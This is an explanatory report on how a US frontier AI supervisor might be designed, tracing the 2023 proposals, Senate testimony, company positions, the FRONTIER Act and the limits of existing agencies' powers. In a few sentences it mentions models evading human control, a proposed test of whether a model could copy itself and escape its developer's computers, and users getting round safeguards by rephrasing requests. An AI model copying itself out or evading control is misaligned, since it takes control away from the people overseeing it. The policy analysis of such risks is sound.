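# Designing a frontier AI supervisor: new agency, existing regulators and enforcement powers

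## What a frontier AI supervisor is and what the 2023 proposals asked of it

A frontier AI supervisor is a public body that checks whether the companies training the most capable AI models obey safety rules, and can sanction those that do not. Bank regulators and aviation authorities do similar work. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision as giving officials strong powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. A supervisor can build expertise and watch for warning signs before it writes detailed rules, so GovAI thinks supervision suits a technology that changes fast.

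Congress had not created a frontier AI supervisor by June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that gave any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create one. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

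*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that appeared seven weeks after a May 2023 Senate hearing on rules for AI, set out what a "supervisory authority" for AI developers might do. Much of the vocabulary of this debate, and many of the tools discussed in it, go back to that paper. Its proposal is easier to understand with some knowledge of the terms and of American administrative law.

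### Models, developers and assessments

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on a broad range of text and other data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. A frontier model is a highly capable foundation model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition says "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They therefore needed a test that a developer could apply in advance, and suggested the amount of computation used in training. They cited an estimate that 10^26 operations would be more than any existing model had used.

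President Biden used that number as the threshold for developers to report to the government in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By May 2025 one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed the threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FRONTIER Act uses the same number, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains, and counts later substantial modifications of a model as well as the original training run. Computation is only a stand-in for danger, because better data and algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less of it, as the 2023 work pointed out. The bill would let the official in charge raise the threshold by rule, but gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it.

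The developer is the company that trains the model, so a hospital that builds an appointment assistant on someone else's model is not a developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the Act's threshold. The Act places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

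Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that developed it. The company may offer a chatbot, sell access through a programming interface, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Use by the company's own staff is called internal use, and a law that covers only deployment does not apply to it.

A required assessment is a risk assessment or dangerous-capability test that the developer must carry out by law, usually before deployment. Testers try to get the model to do something harmful, such as help design a pathogen. They also check how reliably the model does what its developer and users intend.

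### How a regulator works in the United States

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The act that creates and limits those powers, called its enabling statute, often includes authority to write rules. A valid rule binds companies as firmly as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the default procedure. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), reviews them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after that. Before publication, a White House office reviews significant rules for their costs, benefits and fit with the President's policies. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of the three sets of rules it orders.

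Investigation and punishment have their own procedures. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive practices and unfair competition across much of the economy, can use subpoenas, demands for documents and written answers, and orders for special reports, which it can issue even when it suspects no violation (FTC, 2025). If a company refuses, the FTC asks a federal court to order compliance.

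When the FTC's commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. An administrative law judge inside the agency hears the case. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, and the company can appeal their final order to a federal court of appeals. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty, but a federal district court sets it, and the FTC cannot collect it on its own authority. Penalties apply mainly when a company breaches an existing order or rule, or does something it already knew the FTC had held unlawful. A company whose harmful practice is new may therefore be ordered to stop without being fined.

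Courts can also strike down a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the statute, violates a constitutional right or was issued without a required procedure, and they can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Congress can overturn rules through a fast-track procedure and constrain the agency through its budget.

Where the agency sits in government used to make a large difference to who controlled it. The President can dismiss the head of an ordinary executive-branch office at will. An independent commission has several members, and statutes typically let the President remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the FTC by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that an agency that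 issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies exercises executive power, so the President must be able to dismiss its leaders. An AI supervisor with binding powers would do at least some of those things. On the same day the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", a reason that could hardly apply to a new AI body.

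The Court ruled only on the FTC. Its ruling likely extends to other commissions, but that isn't settled. Congress can still give a commission several members, require a quorum or a supermajority for its decisions, and have the Senate confirm its members. These measures slow a President down, but they also slow the agency somewhat. Instead of creating a commission, the FRONTIER Act would give the job to a new Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

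Agencies differ in what they regulate as well as in how they are structured. A sectoral regulator oversees an industry or a kind of harm, such as medicines, aviation, credit or consumer deception, and deals with AI when a company it oversees uses it. A regulator dedicated to AI would start with the model, before anyone knows which industries will adopt it. According to the Congressional Research Service, rules aimed at the technology can hold its developers accountable more directly, but they may be rigid and become outdated as the technology changes.

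### The case for reaching development

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published on 6 July 2023, had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and a law firm, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They noted that authorship did not mean agreement with every claim. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary for GovAI, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of a bias towards the companies "healthy". One reason for suspicion is that the paper discusses licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues conceded could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences.

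Many AI rules of the time applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues considered such rules valuable but expected them to miss some of the gravest risks, for three connected reasons. They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills can appear abruptly, and users keep finding new ones after release. A regulator that oversees hospitals and power stations will not be monitoring a member of the public who discovers that a general-purpose chatbot can help with a weapon. The second reason, the deployment safety problem, is that users find ways around a developer's safeguards, sometimes just by rephrasing a request. The third is proliferation. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running a copy is cheap,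 and copies leak. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites.

The authors gave three further arguments for a regulator to step in before release, which the points above do not establish. Thieves can steal a model before its developer deploys it. Staff and hired testers already use the model before deployment, which blurs the line between developing and deploying. And a company may never release a model, instead using it in-house to produce inventions to sell.

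The evidence behind these arguments is uneven. Researchers already disagreed about whether skills emerge suddenly, as the paper acknowledges. The LLaMA leak is harder to dispute, but it is one case, and the paper cautions that its examples of proliferation may not be typical. The argument from theft and internal use seems the strongest, because it holds however capabilities appear, as long as a model is dangerous before its release.

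The approach also depends on frontier training remaining expensive, which limits it to a small number of rich companies that a supervisor can watch. If millions of people could train such models, according to the paper, it might make more sense to regulate uses and build defences against misuse.

Later proposals also start oversight before deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first have companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As risks rose, companies might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as builders of nuclear plants do. Eventually, they might also need approval. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers cover development, deployment and internal use.

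### Three building blocks and three steps of compliance

The 2023 paper proposes a regime with three parts: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to secure compliance. Developers, independent experts, academics and consumer representatives would develop the standards, which could later become law. Under the initial standards, developers would assess risks, let outside experts examine their models, base deployment decisions on the results, and keep monitoring the models after release.

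Visibility means that the government knows what developers are doing. The government could invite voluntary disclosure, require reports (as securities law does of listed companies), audit developers directly or through third parties, and protect employees who report dangers. The paper also warns that a regulator's files on frontier models would be worth stealing, and advises the regulator to collect only the information it clearly needs and to let few people see it.

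For compliance they described three steps of increasing severity, which a government could combine.

| Step | How it works | When the government acts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation and certification | Developers adopt standards voluntarily, and outside bodies may certify that they meet them | It encourages and helps to organise the scheme |
| Enforcement by a supervisory authority | The law makes the standards binding, and an agency detects and penalises violations | After a violation |
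| Licensing | A developer needs permission to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one | Before the activity begins |

The authors expected self-regulation to be insufficient on its own, but valued it because it would develop the auditors and testing methods that stricter steps need. They reserved licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not contain, and thought it might overburden the developers of 2023's models. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval a medicine needs before it can be sold. Requiring permission to develop a product is less common, but their examples include experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the US government and accept inspections.

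A supervisor could start by publicly naming developers that break the rules, as financial regulators do with insider traders, and it could use fines or civil penalties. In egregious cases, such as a company that ignores repeated instructions to stop releasing models that help cybercriminals, it could revoke the company's licence or otherwise shut it out of the market. Anderljung and colleagues also mentioned that US securities regulators can bar individuals from running listed companies, and that some financial offences carry criminal sentences. To find violations, the supervisor might need to demand information, inspect sites, require audits and receive reports of serious accidents. Ordering a company to halt internal work on a model would go further than excluding it from the market. The 2023 proposals came close to this with the suggestion that further experiments with a severely dangerous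 model could require a regulator's approval, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an explicit power of this kind. In their GovAI summary, Anderljung and colleagues left open what part lawsuits over harm should play.

The 2023 proposals identified risks in regulating too early as well as too late. Methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature, and rules based on them might become fixed before anyone knew whether they worked, or might hinder research that makes models safer. An agency short of technical staff would depend on the companies to understand the technology and could come to adopt their views. A government might also abuse its power over AI development, a risk the proposals linked to the question of where to place the authority.

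The 2023 proposals did not settle which agency should supervise frontier AI. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues declined to say which new or existing agency would do the job best, "though this is of course a very important question". The GovAI summary asks whether the United States needs a new body and, if not, which department should house the supervisor. The choice affects much of the design because an existing agency already has a statute that sets its powers and procedures. If Congress gave the FTC responsibility for the standards without changing its procedures, every contested fine would still have to go through a federal court.

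## The 2023 dispute: a new AI agency or the existing regulators

On 16 May 2023, three witnesses gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee different answers about who should oversee AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a new agency that would license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, also wanted a dedicated regulator, but with broader responsibilities. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred that existing regulators handle particular uses of AI. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that they agreed more than these summaries suggest.

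When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three reforms in plain English, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit models against the standards, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges.

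Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be one based on the amount of computation used in training. He preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, but admitted that this was harder to define. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems. He did not think the models of 2023 called for a licensing agency.

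Marcus proposed a Cabinet-level organisation because he thought there were too many risks, and the technology was moving too fast, for each agency to handle its own part. He wanted models to undergo a safety review before wide release, as medicines do at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). His agency would also monitor models after release and could recall them.

Montgomery called her approach "precision regulation". Congress would regulate specific uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and test high-risk systems for bias and other harms. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." Mainly, she argued that relying on existing regulators would be faster,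 because they could already act on present harms.

But she made substantial concessions. She told Graham that some AI tools might need a licence, and she agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Booker, Richard Durbin and Peter Welch among the senators who supported an AI agency at the hearing. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was doubtful because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that it was often unclear which laws applied. The Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had spent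 most of his career in law enforcement, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

### The proposals and their backers

Blumenthal and Hawley combined their two approaches in a legislative framework they announced in September 2023. It called for an independent body to run a licensing regime, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Companies developing sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations would have to register with that body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could audit companies that applied for licences, and people harmed by AI could sue. The senators also wanted to make clear that AI companies could not rely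 on Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year.

Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act came from an older debate about social media. Welch had introduced a version in the House in 2022, and told the hearing that he and Bennet would try again. He compared their commission to those Congress had created for the railroads and Wall Street. Bennet reintroduced the bill two days later, with wording that extended it to companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms. A commission for digital platforms is designed around products that many people use, so it would be poorly suited to supervising a dangerous model that a company keeps in-house.

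Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a blueprint later that May. *Governing AI* proposed that a new agency license the most capable models, and that the data centres running them also need licences. Courts and existing regulators would apply existing law to the products that companies build on those models. In June, the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to check how people use AI and to license AI software.

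Most of the business comments that summer opposed a new AI agency. The Commerce Department had asked for views on holding AI systems to account, and Google replied that it wanted a central agency to inform sectoral regulators, "rather than a 'Department of A.I.'", as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reported. Google proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, for the central role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted the government to fill gaps in existing law. In July Google and IBM told the White House that they opposed a single AI "super regulator", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Consumer Reports, which does not sell AI models, also preferred an existing agency and thought the FTC was best suited to the job.

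Commercial interest alone doesn't explain this line-up. Google trained frontier models just as OpenAI did, and took the opposite side.

The most thorough objections to a new agency came from free-market analysts such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. According to the institute's *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’*, would-be regulators focus on worst cases and so treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". Products would then need slow, costly certification before sale, delaying better medicine and transport.

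The British government had already chosen to rely on existing regulators. Its white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked the regulators of areas such as workplace safety and competition to apply five shared principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own remits. At first, they would have no new legal duty to do so. Ministers thought a separate AI regulator would cause confusion and interfere with the work of the existing ones.

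### Which arguments hold up

Much of the disagreement arose because the two camps had different problems in mind. Montgomery's example was a bank that discriminates when it grants credit. She said the bank is responsible whether it used software or a loan officer, and four federal agencies had made the same point about their own laws in a joint statement that April. Banks already have regulators, but the misuse of general-purpose chatbots that worried Anderljung and colleagues may fall outside every existing regulator's remit. Hirono also pointed out to Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so rules that sort AI by its use are hard to apply to a system with no fixed use. The case for relying on existing regulators is strong for credit and hiring but weak for the severe risks that define a frontier model.

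Both camps had a point about expertise, because regulating AI takes more than one kind. Marcus wanted to pool scarce technical staff, and Altman noted that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, which makes them easier to watch. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, countered that AI would affect so many sectors that regulators needed to understand the "unique nuances" of each, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. Regulators need people who know models to test whether one can plan a cyberattack, but they also need people who know hospitals to judge a diagnostic tool. Even a specialist body would have to rely on other agencies for some expertise, because much of the government's knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons is classified and held elsewhere.

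The risk of duplication depends on the new agency's scope. If it oversaw all AI, it would second-guess the FDA on medical devices and bank regulators on lending. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars. One handles emissions, for example, and another handles vehicle safety. Such overlap is tolerable when each agency has a separate responsibility. A supervisor limited to frontier models would add a new responsibility and leave the existing ones unchanged. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was more open to the duplication objection than Altman's plan because it also covered models for high-risk situations, where a sectoral regulator often already exists.

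Congress has been very slow, which supports part of Montgomery's argument about speed. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). However, existing regulators are faster than a new agency only where they already have the legal powers they need. An agency whose statute doesn't let it demand a developer's test results also has to wait for Congress.

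When existing powers do cover frontier models, officials can act quickly but sometimes lack clear criteria. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the President. The department's specialists at CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, played only a minor part. Under a statute with published standards, a company would at least know what requirements it had to meet.

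Capture can come from an agency's reliance on the companies for expertise, as Anderljung and colleagues warned, or from rules so expensive that only large companies can afford to follow them, as Marcus told Welch. Altman's answer was to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and to spare start-ups and open-source projects. A high threshold does reduce the cost to small companies, but it doesn't make the agency less dependent on the large ones. It may make that dependence worse, since the supervisor would deal with the same few firms every day. The FTC oversees most of the economy, so it has less reason to adopt any one industry's view. However, Hawley's remark was about agencies in general, over a hundred years. If he was right, existing regulators are also prone to capture, and his argument supports lawsuits more than it supports the FTC.

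The hearing gave some support to critics who feared mission creep, the tendency of an agency to take on more than its original job. Altman proposed licensing a few very powerful future models, and later that morning Welch listed privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation as interests an agency should protect. Those are serious subjects, but an agency responsible for all of them would have little time to test for dangerous capabilities and would end up regulating a lot of ordinary software. Congress can reduce this risk by writing a narrow statute.

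### Hub and spoke

Walker called Google's plan a "hub-and-spoke model". NIST, the hub, would work out how to test and manage AI systems and pass that knowledge to the spokes, the regulators of health, finance, transport and other sectors, which would apply it under their own laws. Regulators would not each have to build a full AI laboratory, and no agency would have to learn every industry. The British white paper proposed a similar structure, in which a central government team would track risks and look for gaps between regulators.

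The model's weakness is that NIST is not a regulator. It can publish a test for dangerous capabilities, but it can't make a developer run the test or act on the result. The spokes have enforcement powers, but a frontier developer may fall outside most of their remits. The model therefore spreads expertise well but does little to close the gap in oversight before deployment. British ministers came close to acknowledging this in February 2024, when they accepted that highly capable general-purpose models challenged their approach and that the developers might eventually need binding rules.

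Microsoft's layered plan kept the sectoral regulators and gave a central regulator real authority over models. This addresses the gap in oversight but requires an act of Congress. Someone must also decide where a model stops and a product begins, which is difficult when a company such as OpenAI makes both.

### Where the companies stood by late 2026

Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a powerful model. Two years earlier he had asked for roughly that. In between, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, the Trump administration had shifted the government's focus from managing AI's risks to winning a race with China, and had begun removing rules it saw as obstacles. But Altman had voiced a similar concern in 2023, when Welch asked him about the perils of an agency. The first he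 named was slowing American companies down while China or someone else moved ahead.

OpenAI took a middle position in June 2026, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

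That last rule makes Blumenthal's warning about resources especially relevant. Transformer judged that CAISI has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. If Congress kept CAISI short of staff, the mandatory evaluation could lapse because nobody had time to finish it. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly and speed up its hiring first, and would introduce the evaluations only once CAISI was ready.

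OpenAI also disagreed with the White House about who should do the testing. It wanted CAISI's civilian scientists, but a presidential order issued the same week put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The company later backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. The endorsement is hard to reconcile with the June paper, because the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary intervene against a model in an emergency.

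Anthropic proposed stronger enforcement than OpenAI but was less specific about which institution would carry it out. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) refers only to an "Agency", which could be new or existing. The agency could seek fines that grow with repeated violations and with a developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. One of the options it offers lawmakers would let the agency forbid further deployments until a developer had corrected a violation.

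Several of Anthropic's suggested safeguards address the 2023 fears about an overreaching regulator. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, for example, or it might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant risk, and not on its own opinion that a model was dangerous. The second restriction would limit mission creep, but it would also make the agency dependent on outside evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature community of them does not yet exist.

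In July 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that "what we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026). The company had agreed to let CAISI and its British counterpart test its models before deployment, ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported. That agreement is voluntary and falls far short of the licensing agency that Microsoft supported in 2023.

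By then, members of Congress were moving towards a compromise between a new agency and the existing regulators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would each have set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and given the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which is close to what Altman asked for in 2023 and rejected in 2025.

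Google changed its position the most. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) keeps the company's old position for everyday uses of AI, where existing law would apply with some amendments. For frontier models, it proposes a new body, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy. Independent directors would share the board with industry representatives. The body could pay market salaries, which would help with the shortage of expertise. Before each major release, member companies would confirm that they had followed their own safety frameworks. Google modelled the body partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

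Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July 2026. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing one too (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

A body of this kind might be quicker to staff than a federal agency, but it would have the kind of dependence on companies that Hawley complained of. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the companies would help to pay for their regulator, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google's answer is federal supervision, with an ultimate veto for the government. A veto is not enough for the advocacy group ARI, whose *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but insists that a government authority must ultimately set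 the standards.

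## What existing US agencies could and could not do about AI

Three weeks before Christina Montgomery told senators that existing regulators could already act on AI's present harms, four of those regulators made the same claim. On 25 April 2023 the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on automated systems in credit, housing and employment. They wrote, "Existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination*, 2023). Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, gave the better-known version, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," in an announcement the CFPB published the same day (CFPB, 2023).

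In the statement, the four agencies promised to enforce their existing laws, whatever tool a company used to break them. It created no new duties or powers. Khan was right that none of those laws excuses a company because software made the decision, but they may still not cover a particular AI system. Most of them govern a relationship, such as that between a lender and a borrower, and a developer with a new model on its own computers may not yet be in one.

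### Credit, jobs and housing

The CFPB enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. In May 2022 the bureau advised lenders that they must give those reasons even if they use a model that is too complex to explain. It also polices unfair, deceptive and abusive conduct in consumer finance, and can seek compensation for customers as well as penalties.

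The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and can sue private employers for back pay and damages. In August 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 after the EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division sues under several statutes, including the Fair Housing Act. In 2022 it sued Meta under that act, alleging that the company's algorithms relied on race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements. Meta paid the maximum penalty, about $115,000, and agreed to change the system.

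Two safety regulators have stronger tools within narrower fields. The FDA can require a company to get clearance or approval before selling software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall of cars whose driving software has a safety defect, though it does not approve cars before sale.

These powers work well when AI does something that a law already forbids, but their use also depends on who runs the agencies. In January 2025 the EEOC removed from its website a May 2023 document on how employers should check hiring software for discriminatory effects. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including an interpretive rule on digital marketers and a policy statement on abusive conduct, both of which it had listed in its April 2023 announcement as protections against misuse of technology. An executive order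 of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Complaints about biased algorithms often take that form. The statutes stayed in place, but companies had less official advice on how to follow them and less reason to expect a lawsuit.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has the broadest remit of the four agencies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It would be deceptive, for example, for a developer to advertise safeguards it doesn't have. An unfair practice is one that does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, when they could not reasonably have avoided it and the harm is greater than any benefit to them or to competition.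 Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, so it is more useful against a dangerous product that its maker describes honestly.

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena and was published by the Washington Post. Investigators wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed people by generating false statements about them. They also asked how the company trained its models, how it assessed risk before releasing a new one, and about a bug that had exposed some users' payment details that March. So a consumer-protection agency can ask about a frontier developer's safety work, but this demand came more than seven months after ChatGPT's release and was about possible harm to consumers. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to submit special reports on how they tested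 companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.

In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC came close to treating a failure to test as an offence in itself. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid acted unfairly because it took no reasonable steps to prevent this, such as checking the system's accuracy before using it or tracking its errors afterwards. In the settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to assess the risks of any similar system before adopting it, but this requirement applied to only one company and came after years of harm.

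Rite Aid also had to delete its customers' images and any models built with them. The FTC first used this remedy, sometimes called algorithmic disgorgement, in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to destroy the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but for most of them it was on by default. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

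For a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, an FTC order to delete the model could cost far more than most fines. But the remedy depends on how the company got its data, so the FTC could order the deletion of a harmless model trained on stolen photographs but not of a dangerous one trained on lawfully obtained data. The remedy has also had little testing in court, because Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not contest the case.

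The FTC has since narrowed its view of what it can punish. In September 2024 it charged Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, over a feature that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. It argued that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson. On 22 December 2025 the commission, by then chaired by Ferguson, set aside the order. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action*, it found that the alleged facts did not violate section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners traced the decision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had told the agency to review all its final orders. Rytr's was the first order the agency set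 aside under that review.

In *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), Parker Poe reads the reversal as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculation about what users might do with a product. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects the agency to want evidence of consumer harm before it calls something unfair. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order, Citing the Trump Administration's AI* notes that the FTC said it would still pursue companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

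### The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department has come closer to supervising frontier developers than any of those four agencies. Its first attempt rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President collect information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used that power to make developers report to Commerce on any model above the 10^26 threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

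Developers had to tell Commerce what training runs they were carrying out or planning, how they protected model weights from theft, and how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had done for certain dangers, including whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to make biological weapons.

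The government could therefore see test results before a model's release. But the order did not let Commerce block the release, and at first a developer that had run no tests had no results to report. The penalties were also light for companies of this size. Under the Act, someone who wilfully refuses to provide information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make them quarterly. It had not finished the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order requiring the reports. Because the requirement came from an executive order, a new President could end it on his first day without asking Congress.

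### The export-control letter of June 2026

Export controls gave Commerce a way to stop a model, which the reporting duty had not. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to export or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general release with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

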